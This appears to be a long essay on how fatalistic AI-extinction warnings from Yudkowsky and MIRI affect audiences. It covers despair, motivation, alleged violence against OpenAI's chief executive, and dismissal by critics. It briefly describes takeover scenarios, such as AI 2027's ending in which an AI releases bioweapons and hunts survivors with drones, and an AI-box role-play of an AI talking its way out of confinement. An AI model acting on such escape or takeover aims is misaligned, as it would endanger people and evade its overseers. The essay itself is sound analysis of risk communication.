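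Patel's last question was how a motivated young person could start looking for something useful to do. Yudkowsky mentioned programs that try to steer people into alignment research, but doubted that they were working. He thought the hard part was learning to tell good work from bad. He suggested asking whether a proposal contains a central insight that its author can state simply. If it is only an elaborate mechanism, he said, it probably resembles the designs of people who think they have invented a perpetual motion machine. He admitted that he couldn't solve the larger problem with a sentence on a podcast.

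His answer to a similar question from Fridman was bleaker. He advised young people not to expect a long life and not to put off their happiness to the distant future. He also said that they should be ready to help in case he was wrong, and that he would go down fighting himself. But the first part of his answer is advice about living with the forecast, and someone who followed only that part would be resigned in the sense used here.

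Yudkowsky asked for nearly the same thing in his TED talk as in his TIME article. He told the TED audience that he had no realistic plan and that his "best bad take" was an international ban on large training runs, with monitoring of data centers and a willingness to risk armed conflict. In TIME, he had told readers about the public's sensible reactions before making his demands, whereas at TED he immediately followed the demand by saying that he didn't expect it to happen and expected everyone to die.

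A message can make a concrete demand and still be fatalistic if it gives people no reason to think the demand could succeed. At the very end, he offered some slight hope of success. He said it was not his place to decide that humanity would choose to die and so warn no one, and that perhaps humanity would wake up one morning and decide to live. He did not explain how anyone in the room could make that more likely.

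### MIRI turns to the public

Despite this pessimism, MIRI (2024) wrote in its strategy update the following January that it was positively surprised by the reception of the Bankless interview and the TIME article. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and, according to MIRI's April newsletter, led to some concerned questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI was also encouraged that hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

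So MIRI was encouraged by an interview in which its co-founder had offered almost no hope. This is weak evidence against the idea that people stop listening to hopeless messages. Page views measure only attention, and the article that drew them also contained a demand. The public had just discovered ChatGPT, and Hinton and Bengio had begun to voice similar fears. None of this shows how people would have responded to a more hopeful version of the same warning.

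The update almost reverses what Yudkowsky had told Bankless about where hope might come from. Until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in a political one. It changed its mind partly because it had become even less hopeful about technical work and partly because its public statements had gone better than expected. It thought the overall situation looked only "a little less bleak" than a year before.

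MIRI's main goal was now an international agreement to stop work on smarter-than-human AI. In case governments wouldn't go that far, it also proposed that they build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical systems to halt development if they later decided to. The off switch was a more modest request than the one in TIME, since a senator who thinks extinction unlikely could still vote to have the option.

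In a second document, its communications strategy from May, MIRI (2024) gave ordinary people a part in the plan. It argued that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. On Bankless, Yudkowsky had left open what people should do once they understand the danger. By this reasoning, they can help by making their opinion known, even if they know nothing about computers.

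Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, added a dissent to the January update. She expected more from technical evidence aimed at AI companies, regulators and governments' scientific advisers than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and she didn't want to count on substantial regulation within the following one to three years.

By the end of 2024, a former teacher on MIRI's own communications team had named apathy as the enemy in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, and counted "telling ourselves that there's nothing we can do anyway" as a form of it. Someone who had heard only the Bankless interview might reasonably have got the idea that nothing could be done from Yudkowsky. MIRI could not easily fix this by dropping his forecast, because it had also committed itself to candid communication.

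### The condition in the book's title

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, mainly claims that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies," researchers warn* quotes the claim in full.

If we ignore other ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, this splits p(doom) into two parts:

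p(doom) = chance that someone builds it × chance that everyone dies if they do

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built, but their claim leaves open whether anyone will build it. Suppose a reader thinks superintelligence would be 99% likely to kill everyone, and that there is a 60% chance governments will prevent anyone from building it. That reader's p(doom) is about 40%, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about what governments will do.

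The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, keeps this condition, saying that AI will end humanity "unless we change course". According to a version on a bookseller's site, Yudkowsky and Soares also explain what it would take to survive. On Bankless, by contrast, Yudkowsky had no winning strategy to explain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written in TIME in 2023 that everyone would die if humanity went ahead with building superhuman AI. In 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put that condition in its title, where even people who never opened the book would see it.

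The condition is also very demanding, because "anyone" includes the least careful company, which could carry on after the most careful ones stopped. For example, if ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of building superintelligence, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65%. Persuading five of them to stop would lower it to 41%, but a reader who thinks only about the groups that carry on may feel that nothing has been achieved. In 2022, Yudkowsky had made the same point about rival laboratories.

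The title is in one respect more pessimistic than the claim, because it leaves out the words about current techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky told the TED audience that people could probably solve alignment with unlimited time and retries, and that the trouble is having to succeed on the first critical try. Someone who reads only the cover could wrongly conclude that he thinks no one will ever be able to build superintelligence safely.

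Other people have repeated the claim with its condition more or less intact. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls loss of control the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast episode with Soares from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, presents the book's warning as one about what will happen if we stay on our present path. But The Decoder also reports that Yudkowsky compares the inevitability of the outcome to the laws of physics. He is talking about what would happen after someone builds a superintelligence, though readers could easily conclude that the whole disaster is inevitable.

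### What MIRI asked people to do

After the book, MIRI's requests became much more specific. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It told donors that it had moved from technical research to raising the alarm, and asked them to help the world find "a viable path forward". Less than three years earlier, Yudkowsky had been unsure what to do with $50 million. The fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million, but the shortfall alone doesn't show that the message failed, because donors have many reasons to give or not.

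By August 2026, MIRI had a web page for people who wanted to get involved. It described the race to superintelligence as "likely to end in human extinction" and an urgent international pause as the best chance of survival. It listed things Americans could do that day, such as asking their representatives to push for a pause. They could also pledge to join a march in Washington that would go ahead only if 100,000 other people pledged too.

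Economists call an arrangement like this an assurance contract. It addresses a common reason people stay home, the fear that too few others will turn up. People who pledge lose almost nothing if the total falls short, and they know they will be part of a very large crowd if it doesn't. In the terms used here, the arrangement strengthens collective efficacy. It does not show that a march would change any politician's mind, so people could still doubt that marching would work.

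In September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares marked the book's first anniversary with a post calling for "all hands on deck", which people say when they think more help could still make a difference. Yudkowsky had earlier worried on Bankless that new arrivals would mostly bring bad ideas.

MIRI took its message to a much wider audience that November with "Do Not Accept", a campaign that borrows the language of terms and conditions. It includes outdoor advertising in New York and a video that MIRI planned to show in cinemas. MIRI's chief executive said the aim was to let people see what AI companies were signing them up for, "and say no". Unlike the end of the TED talk, the campaign presents superintelligence as something that companies are building without permission and that the public can refuse.

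But rcc (2026) points out in a LessWrong comment, *rcc's Shortform*, that the campaign leaves out the argument. The video claims that superintelligence threatens everything we love but gives no reason, and neither the video nor the website explains what superintelligence is. Viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. rcc doesn't object to emotional appeals, but thinks the emotion has to be attached to the right thing. The video makes people feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without connecting it to extinction.

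One reader replied that the connection was familiar enough from films like *The Terminator*, that many people already distrust AI companies, and that the arguments could come later. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad customer service chatbots and jokes about its mistakes, which makes the films seem irrelevant.

This is hard to settle without testing the video on people who know nothing about the subject. But the criticism points to a different weakness from the one in the 2023 interviews. Yudkowsky gave Bankless listeners a detailed account of the threat and very little to do about it, whereas the campaign gives viewers something to do but may not give them enough reason to believe in the threat.

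### How much of the fatalism is left

MIRI has largely stopped implying to the public that little can be done. In 2026, its web page listed two actions visitors could take and a reason to think their presence would count. It contained nothing like the advice Yudkowsky gave young people on Fridman's podcast.

MIRI's underlying expectations seem to have changed much less. The web page's phrase "best chance of survival" is consistent with MIRI's view in 2024 that policy work would very probably fail but that everything else looked worse. A plan with a 2% chance of working is the best chance if every other plan has a 1% chance, but humanity would still probably die.

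Yudkowsky's own estimates support the same conclusion. If his p(doom) is above 95% and he thinks superintelligence would be about 99% likely to kill everyone, he must put the chance that someone builds it at about 96% or more. A reader who knows his p(doom) and the title of his book can infer that he expects the warning to fail.

That still isn't fatalism as defined here. A campaign with a 4% chance of preventing extinction is well worth joining, and MIRI now tells people how to join it. The change is substantial for an audience that hears only the recent message, but many people will hear the older one too. Kraus's (2025) review of the book for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, begins with the announcement of "death with dignity" on April 1, 2022.

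## How people who accept the forecast respond: giving up, working harder or acting in desperation

Someone who hears the bleaker message and believes it still has to decide what to do. Critics mostly worry that such a person will give up, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People work for a goal according to how much difference they expect their effort to make.
2. If the chance of success is close to zero, that difference feels like nothing.
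3. So people who think survival is nearly impossible stop working for it.

Some mathematics supports the second step. If humanity would have only a 0.1% chance of survival even with everybody's best efforts, those efforts add at most 0.1 percentage points. The slope of Yudkowsky's logistic success curve at a survival probability p is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. A researcher whose work would raise the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 at even odds would therefore raise it by only about 1 in 25 million when p is 0.1%.

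But a small difference can still be worth a lot:

expected benefit = added chance of survival × value of survival

If survival means eight billion lives, a one in 25 million chance of securing it saves 320 lives in expectation, more than most careers do. The argument therefore fails for anyone who cares about strangers and will multiply large stakes by small probabilities. It works better for people who mainly want to save themselves. By Speyer's figure, one in 25 million is about the risk of a serious crash on four short drives, and hardly anyone would give up a career to avoid that. But one in 100,000 wouldn't be much of a selfish reason either, so such a person might not have changed careers even if humanity had seemed to have a 50% chance of survival.

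The argument also assumes that people are sure of the forecast. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity's odds of avoiding doom are one in 1,000 and a 10% chance that they are even. This person's p(doom) is about 95%, but their work improves humanity's chances by about one in a million on average, roughly 25 times as much as if they were sure the odds were one in 1,000.

Giving up is sometimes sensible. One commenter on the 2022 post imagined somebody who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be so valuable, then refuses to reconsider as the evidence against it grows. That person would do better to work on flying cars. This is a good argument for dropping a particular project, such as a line of alignment research that isn't working, but a weaker one for dropping the whole problem, since someone who gives up on research can still campaign for a treaty.

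### Ways to keep going

The reader who summarized Yudkowsky's post described two ways of giving up, which were lying in bed with paralyzing depression and spending a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. The reader suggested that people could avoid both by changing their psychology, their beliefs or their goals. Ideally, they would change their psychology by learning to work on a nearly hopeless task without being discouraged, but the reader thought that few people manage this. Changing their beliefs would mean adopting false hope, which distorts people's other judgments, so Yudkowsky chose to change the goal to dignity.

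A new goal helps only if people care about it, and a forum user called AI_WAIFU did not care about dignity. Whatever the odds, AI_WAIFU wrote, adopting that goal was "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level. AI_WAIFU expected to fight much harder for a future worth living in, pictured in the comment as a volcano lair with catgirls, and did not want to survive and then look back on having aimed for dignity. This objection is about motivation, so a person could agree with it and still fully accept Yudkowsky's forecast. Another reader suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, which would not change any of its probabilities.

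Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, made a fuller proposal in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The phrase "play to your outs" comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player is about to lose and has one draw left from a shuffled deck of 40 cards, two of which could win the game. The player has a 5% chance of drawing one of them, and should use the current turn to make sure that either card would win, even if a more defensive move would make the likely defeat less lopsided.

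A card player who is far behind knows that most draws lose but keeps looking for a way to win. Ladish thinks this approach is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's and differs only in mood. He says hope helps him get up in the morning, and he sees no conflict between hope and long odds.

The main problem with the image is that a card player can count the outs. In the discussion of Ladish's post, one commenter warned that people facing a danger like AI will never know all of their outs, so someone who plays to the few they can think of may destroy others they hadn't noticed. Another imagined a hundred people each playing to their own outs and getting in one another's way. Ladish admitted that he didn't know of any outs at the time. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping someone would find one.

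That is very close to Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for an unknown miracle, so the choice between the two slogans is mostly about which one gets people to work. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, but not that his own phrase would suit people in general. One defender of "dying with dignity" argued that it helps people choose between plans, because even if every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, they may still be able to tell that one is more dignified than another.

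### What readers said about themselves

The 2022 post motivated some readers to work on alignment. One said that the post, along with a technical report on an unsolved alignment problem, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, since they could no longer expect the experts to save the world. Another described the same experience and said they had decided to change their life "somewhat radically". Both seem to have felt that their help was more necessary because they believed nobody had a solution.

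Others found it very distressing. One reader said it had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health, partly because distressed researchers would get less done. On another forum, a reader objected to the word "dignity". A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI apologized for the distress and suggested that, if the word motivated some people and upset others, somebody could explain how to set a web browser to replace "dignity" with a sillier word.

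There are a few signs of resignation too. One reader who agreed with the post said that if they had an idea that could survive the criticism they imagined from Yudkowsky, they would be working on it. They had none, so they only cultivated their garden. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing had hurt their motivation. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

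The colleague at MIRI concluded that people differ. He thought Yudkowsky's attitude can make people lose motivation and AI_WAIFU's can make them lose touch with reality, so everyone should try both and keep whichever works. This is sensible advice for choosing a slogan, since anyone who dislikes thinking about dignity can stop. It helps less with the forecast, because someone who has come to believe that everyone will die can't simply try out a different belief.

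Comments like these show that the post motivated some readers and discouraged others, but not which effect was larger, because people who give up on a subject have little reason to keep discussing it. Suppose that after reading a post, ten people start working on the problem and 50 do less work on it. If five of the ten and one of the 50 write about this in the comments, motivated readers will outnumber discouraged ones five to one in the thread, even though the post discouraged five times as many people as it motivated.

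The comments also don't show how much work each person went on to do. A dozen beginners who resolve to study alignment may not make up for one leading researcher who slows down, and some of the beginners would have started anyway. Upvotes don't measure motivation either. One reader upvoted the post because they wished they could give Yudkowsky a hug. Estimating the message's average effect would require an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to see it or not.

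### Valentine's proposal for 2028

Even people who respond to a warning by working harder may not keep it up. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) argued that people around LessWrong had been trying to frighten one another into action for about two decades. Fear is useful in a burning house, where everyone needs to get out at once, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, frightened people will wear themselves out long before it goes under. Valentine thought burnout was especially likely when a problem feels urgent and nothing people do seems to help.

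Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and says he once used fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". He suspects that some of the gloom comes from early emotional pain that people project onto the world. He compares the gloom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. He offers no direct evidence for this theory and allows that it may be wrong, but his worry about exhaustion doesn't depend on it.

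He proposed that people pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in 2025, rather than asking anyone to stop at once. He likened this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. He also wanted people to describe a future they would like, because it is easier to steer toward something than away from it. For example, a toddler will give up a toxic marker more willingly for a colorful whisk than for nothing.

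Many people replied that Valentine had picked the wrong year. One commenter thought that most people who expected advanced AI soon meant 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of the forecasts on record. Valentine said he hadn't known this. He had been thinking of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. One of its writers told him that his own forecast was now 50% by the end of 2028.

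A stronger reply was that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive but would reveal very little about how dangerous it will be. The commenter compared the obvious test, building superintelligence and seeing whether anything terrible happens, to pulling a trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. Valentine's test therefore can't settle whether the fatalists are right. People could still use it to judge whether they have been working at a pace they can't sustain, though they don't need to wait until 2028 to do that.

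Several people made this last point in the LessWrong discussion. One agreed that burnout was real but called sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 "exactly the wrong policy", arguing that it would be better to rest first and work hardest near the end. Another said it had taken about a decade to get over the despair of learning about extinction risk, along with other personal disappointments, but reported now being happier and more productive. A third reported working 50 to 70 hours a week and expected to work about as hard if the forecast moved five years closer or 15 years further away. He liked what he was building and took his deadlines from its users. The resignation argument doesn't describe him well, because his effort doesn't seem to depend on the forecast.

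One commenter suggested that inaction sometimes comes before belief in doom, not after it as critics fear. Someone who is already avoiding overdue bills and dirty dishes may find the end of the world a convenient excuse, since it makes dealing with any smaller problem look pointless. A survey could then find that people with a high p(doom) do less, even if the message had not caused any of them to give up.

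### Desperate action

A third kind of listener accepts the forecast and decides that ordinary efforts will fail but, instead of giving up, looks for something extreme that might succeed. In the comments on the 2022 post, one reader wrote that "a cornered rat should always fight" and that people should break moral rules if doing so added even 0.001% to the odds of survival. Another replied that people are so bad at judging such tiny gains that they often do harm when they mean to help.

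A commenter pointed out to Ladish that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment. A slogan that inspires many good researchers could therefore still do harm overall if it convinced a few people that dangerous plans were necessary. Ladish accepted the concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example isn't very reassuring, since Aum's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

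On April 10, 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at about 4 a.m. and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, they say, he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

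The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO is charged with attempted murder in state court and also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says police found a document on him titled "Your Last Warning", which called for people to kill AI executives and investors and listed their names and supposed addresses. The document also discussed "our impending extinction", according to the Associated Press. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), which also reports that a judge in July set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

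The best evidence of a link to doom messages comes from Moreno-Gama himself. Longview Investigations, a journalism project, had interviewed him in January after noticing that he had asked in an online forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. He said he had really been drawn to the subject by the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, all prominent advocates of stopping or slowing AI, and that their opponents usually lacked good answers. He had also told a reporter he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with murdering a health insurance executive.

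So warnings of extinction probably helped to form his beliefs. It is much less clear that hopelessness did. He told the interviewer that if more people knew what he knew, they would band together and stop AI in time, which is nearly the opposite of fatalism. Asked whether somebody should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much of a dent. The document allegedly asked others to join him. All of this suggests a person who believed that the threat was extreme and that collective action could still end it. He may have lost faith in peaceful methods between January and April, but the interview can't show that. And if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, fear of AI may have determined whom he attacked without being the main reason he became violent. (The interviewer had found him earnest and cogent in January.)

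Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, as saying that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young people even when it never calls for violence. She also pointed to November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that warn about AI, and that ignoring their concerns can itself breed extremism.

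Weiss-Blatt's claim plausibly describes what can happen, but two cases don't show how often it happens, or whether a fatalistic warning is more dangerous than an equally frightening one that offers a way out. A study of average effects could easily miss the danger, because a message might make nearly everyone slightly more willing to write to a senator while pushing one listener in ten million toward violence.

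The campaign groups have tried to keep such people away from violence. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says the suspect had only joined its public chat server, where he posted 34 messages. Stop AI said it had answered his question about violence by telling him firmly that he would be banned, after which he stopped posting on its forum. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Banning someone from a forum doesn't give them that alternative, and neither does a warning that leaves frightened people with no lawful way to help.

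## How near-certainty can lead audiences to dismiss the warning

Many listeners feel neither despair nor desperation because they don't believe the forecast. One commenter on the 2022 post described a brother who had decided not to worry about advanced AI. The brother saw Yudkowsky as a respected "alarmist" who came across as cultish and obviously wrong. The brother's main examples were Roko's Basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it, and Yudkowsky's secrecy about experiments in which he role-played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. The commenter couldn't blame the brother, since few people feel obliged to study the arguments of what looks like a doomsday cult.

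Neither example has anything to do with probability, and the brother might have stopped listening just as quickly if Yudkowsky had put p(doom) at 20%. People dismiss the warning for several reasons, and a speaker can address only some of them.

### Too extreme to be true

In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), repeating that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". After Alexander replied, Pinker published a longer essay in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker then points out that Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity,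 between one in five and one in three, is higher than the chance of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

Alexander is far from certain of doom, yet Pinker still finds his figure absurd. The log scale from the 2022 post helps show why a lower number does so little here. For a listener whose own p(doom) is 0.1%, a speaker who says 95% is about 14 bits away, and one who says 25% is still more than 8 bits away. For a listener who starts at 5%, the same change shrinks the gap from 8.5 bits to 2.7. Giving a more moderate estimate therefore helps most with people who were already somewhat worried.

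Part of the problem is a misreading, which is easier to fix. Pinker notes that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and only about six weeks away, which makes it sound like their date for extinction. AI 2027 used that year for the building of artificial general intelligence, and its scenario puts the extinction in 2030. Enough people had misread the title that the authors added a clarification at the top.

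Alexander's October reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), partly attacks incredulity. He lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much smarter. In 2022, for example, models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. Alexander argues that each generation will be more capable than the last and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human level.

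That record is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a prediction about AI is too far-fetched. But it only makes superhuman AI easier to believe in, and a listener could accept all of it without seeing why such a system would kill everyone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, is close to this position. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but says he has never seen anyone explain well why it would kill everyone. He thinks Coxon didn't try, and he found the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book unconvincing, though he enjoyed it as science fiction.

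Speakers who don't describe how extinction would happen seem to have no argument, but describing it requires a story with many steps. Five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all happening. A speaker can say that the story is one of many possible routes, but audiences remember its details, such as the drones. A better argument might persuade Marcus, but a lower probability estimate or a softer tone would not.

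### Certainty that nobody has earned

Other listeners accept that extinction is possible but can't see how anyone could know the odds. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, wants serious conversations about how to stop AI from killing everyone, but doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to start them. He recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters to account by defining each event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. This method doesn't work for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true.

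Shendruk adds that an expert who states a p(doom) asks people to trust their reputation rather than a method. She doesn't think a survey solves this, because an average of baseless numbers is also baseless. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

This objection applies to every estimate, including the reassuring ones. LeCun's "below 0.01%" rests on no better method than Yudkowsky's "above 95%", and believing the odds are unknowable is no reason to ignore the danger. But the objection is stronger against near-certainty than against a middling number, because anyone who claims near-certainty has to explain why so many well-informed people are wrong.

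Some listeners take the risk seriously and reject only the near-certainty. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, and perhaps an 8% chance that AI will cause a similar catastrophe in other ways. The reviewer wrote the review to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares shouldn't be so sure, and a lower estimate from them would have removed most of the disagreement.

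Harford would want a different sort of forecast. He describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chances of disasters of various sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe how often the smaller disasters happen and may learn something about the larger ones from that. The systems put the chance that AI will kill around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody can check those figures yet, but a speaker who also made predictions about smaller disasters would at least give the audience something to test.

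### A century of failed prophecies

A listener can also dismiss a warning because other people gave similar ones before. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) traces popular fears of technological doom back to the First World War. Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Later generations expected the end to come from radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter or global warming.

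Landau-Taylor thinks fears of civilizational collapse follow a pattern. Careful thinkers describe something that could destroy civilization under certain assumptions, then popularizers drop the assumptions and say it will happen soon. The public waits 20 or 30 years and loses interest, even though no one has refuted the original argument. If the wait for AI began with ChatGPT in 2022, most people would lose interest between 2042 and 2052.

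In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives an earlier example of fatalism in the sense used here. Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, wrote in 1979 that the world was moving toward a nuclear war and that he didn't believe "anything can be done to prevent it". Mueller says this certainty undercut Morgenthau's credibility as the years passed. He also criticizes people who give a 10% chance of doom, because they can claim to have been 90% right if everyone is still alive in ten years.

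Giving a lower probability of doom only replaces one complaint with another. Audiences can prove a forecaster who is certain wrong, but they suspect one who hedges of trying to make that impossible. Yudkowsky partly avoids the first problem by refusing to give dates, which leaves him more open to the second.

The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every such prediction that people can look back on was bound to be wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to the predictions of worldwide famine in the 1970s, since many people would have survived to confirm them. Some warnings also failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor counts toxic pollution among the false alarms, but he also says wealthy countries made industry pay for filters, incinerators and safer landfills.

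When people avert a predicted disaster, the speaker who warned of it can claim credit only if the warning was conditional. Someone who says that everybody will die unless governments act has not been refuted when governments act and everybody lives. Morgenthau ruled out that defense when he said nothing could be done. A clear request for action therefore protects a speaker's reputation better than a lower estimate of the probability of disaster does.

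Repeated warnings may also affect people who believe them. In an older article complaining about a "drumbeat of doom", Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that the grim outlook meant they had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. This response is closer to resignation than dismissal, and the survey can't show that the warnings caused it.

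### Calm that doesn't fit the claim

People judge sincerity partly by behavior, and some who warn of extinction seem relaxed about it. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the blogger Alex Wennerberg complains that Hubinger announced his estimate of more than 10% as if it were a fun fact. Harford also remarks on Hubinger's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark".

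Wennerberg's other example has the opposite fault. In a long, carefully qualified post in November 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was maybe a 20% chance that, within a year, AI would leave the reader dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg assumes both men mean what they say and thinks they have trained themselves to stay level-headed about a terrible subject. But he says he and most other people would go out of their minds if they believed such a thing, so the calm makes the belief hard to credit.

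He does not doubt the sincerity of Stop AI's members, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates and lived in homeless shelters to devote themselves to the cause. But he also says they seem "a little bit mad", so speakers who avoid sounding detached may sound unhinged instead. The brother who stopped listening to Yudkowsky was put off by something closer to the impression of being unhinged than to detachment.

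Calm is poor evidence of insincerity. Surgeons are calm about operations that may kill the patient, and people with a fatal diagnosis often go back to work. Wennerberg seems more bothered by the mismatch between the danger and the response. Hubinger believes AI might kill everyone and works at a company that builds it. The group behind *AI 2027* calls a plan to stop building superintelligence unrealistic and prefers building it more slowly and carefully. Wennerberg contrasts them with Gregory Conti, a conservative writer who wants to shut it all down.

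A speaker could narrow that mismatch without shouting by calling for measures as drastic as the danger, as Yudkowsky did in TIME. Giving a lower probability would also help, since staying calm looks much less strange when the stated risk is 1% than when it is 20%.

### The warning as a sales pitch

Coxon seems to have expected some readers to suspect the AI companies' motives, because he wrote in his resignation post that the fear inside them was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors who pay that much want the most powerful technology in history. He suggests that describing AI as able to wipe out civilization also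 makes it sound able to handle everyday work such as email.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects this suspicion and the related ones that companies want to distract people from present harms or want rules only the largest firms could meet. He points out that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, over half of the 1,580 researchers had a p(doom) of at least 10%. Most of them were academics with no company ties.

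He also notes that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

This is strong evidence that the people giving the warnings believe them. Serazio's claim that the warnings help to sell the product, "intentional or not", could still be true, because an honest warning that a product is dangerously powerful may attract buyers who want a powerful product.

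Stating a lower probability would not help, since Hubinger's 10% was enough to set off the latest round of suspicion that such warnings are a sales pitch. What the speaker asks for matters more than the number. An executive who describes the danger but keeps selling the product looks like an advertiser, unlike someone who asks governments to shut down the whole industry. MIRI sells no AI and wants a halt, so its warnings should be harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

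Listeners don't always make that distinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball mentions Yudkowsky and Soares's book but mainly argues that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. He thinks the best reply to that story addresses its framing rather than its probabilities.

Some people also have an interest in making audiences suspicious of the warnings. Johnston (2026) writes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that after Coxon resigned, industry insiders and political groups promoted the idea that the warnings were a "psyop". He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicize AI risk, and that they deserve skepticism too. Speakers can disclose who pays them, but they can't do much about a campaign to discredit them.

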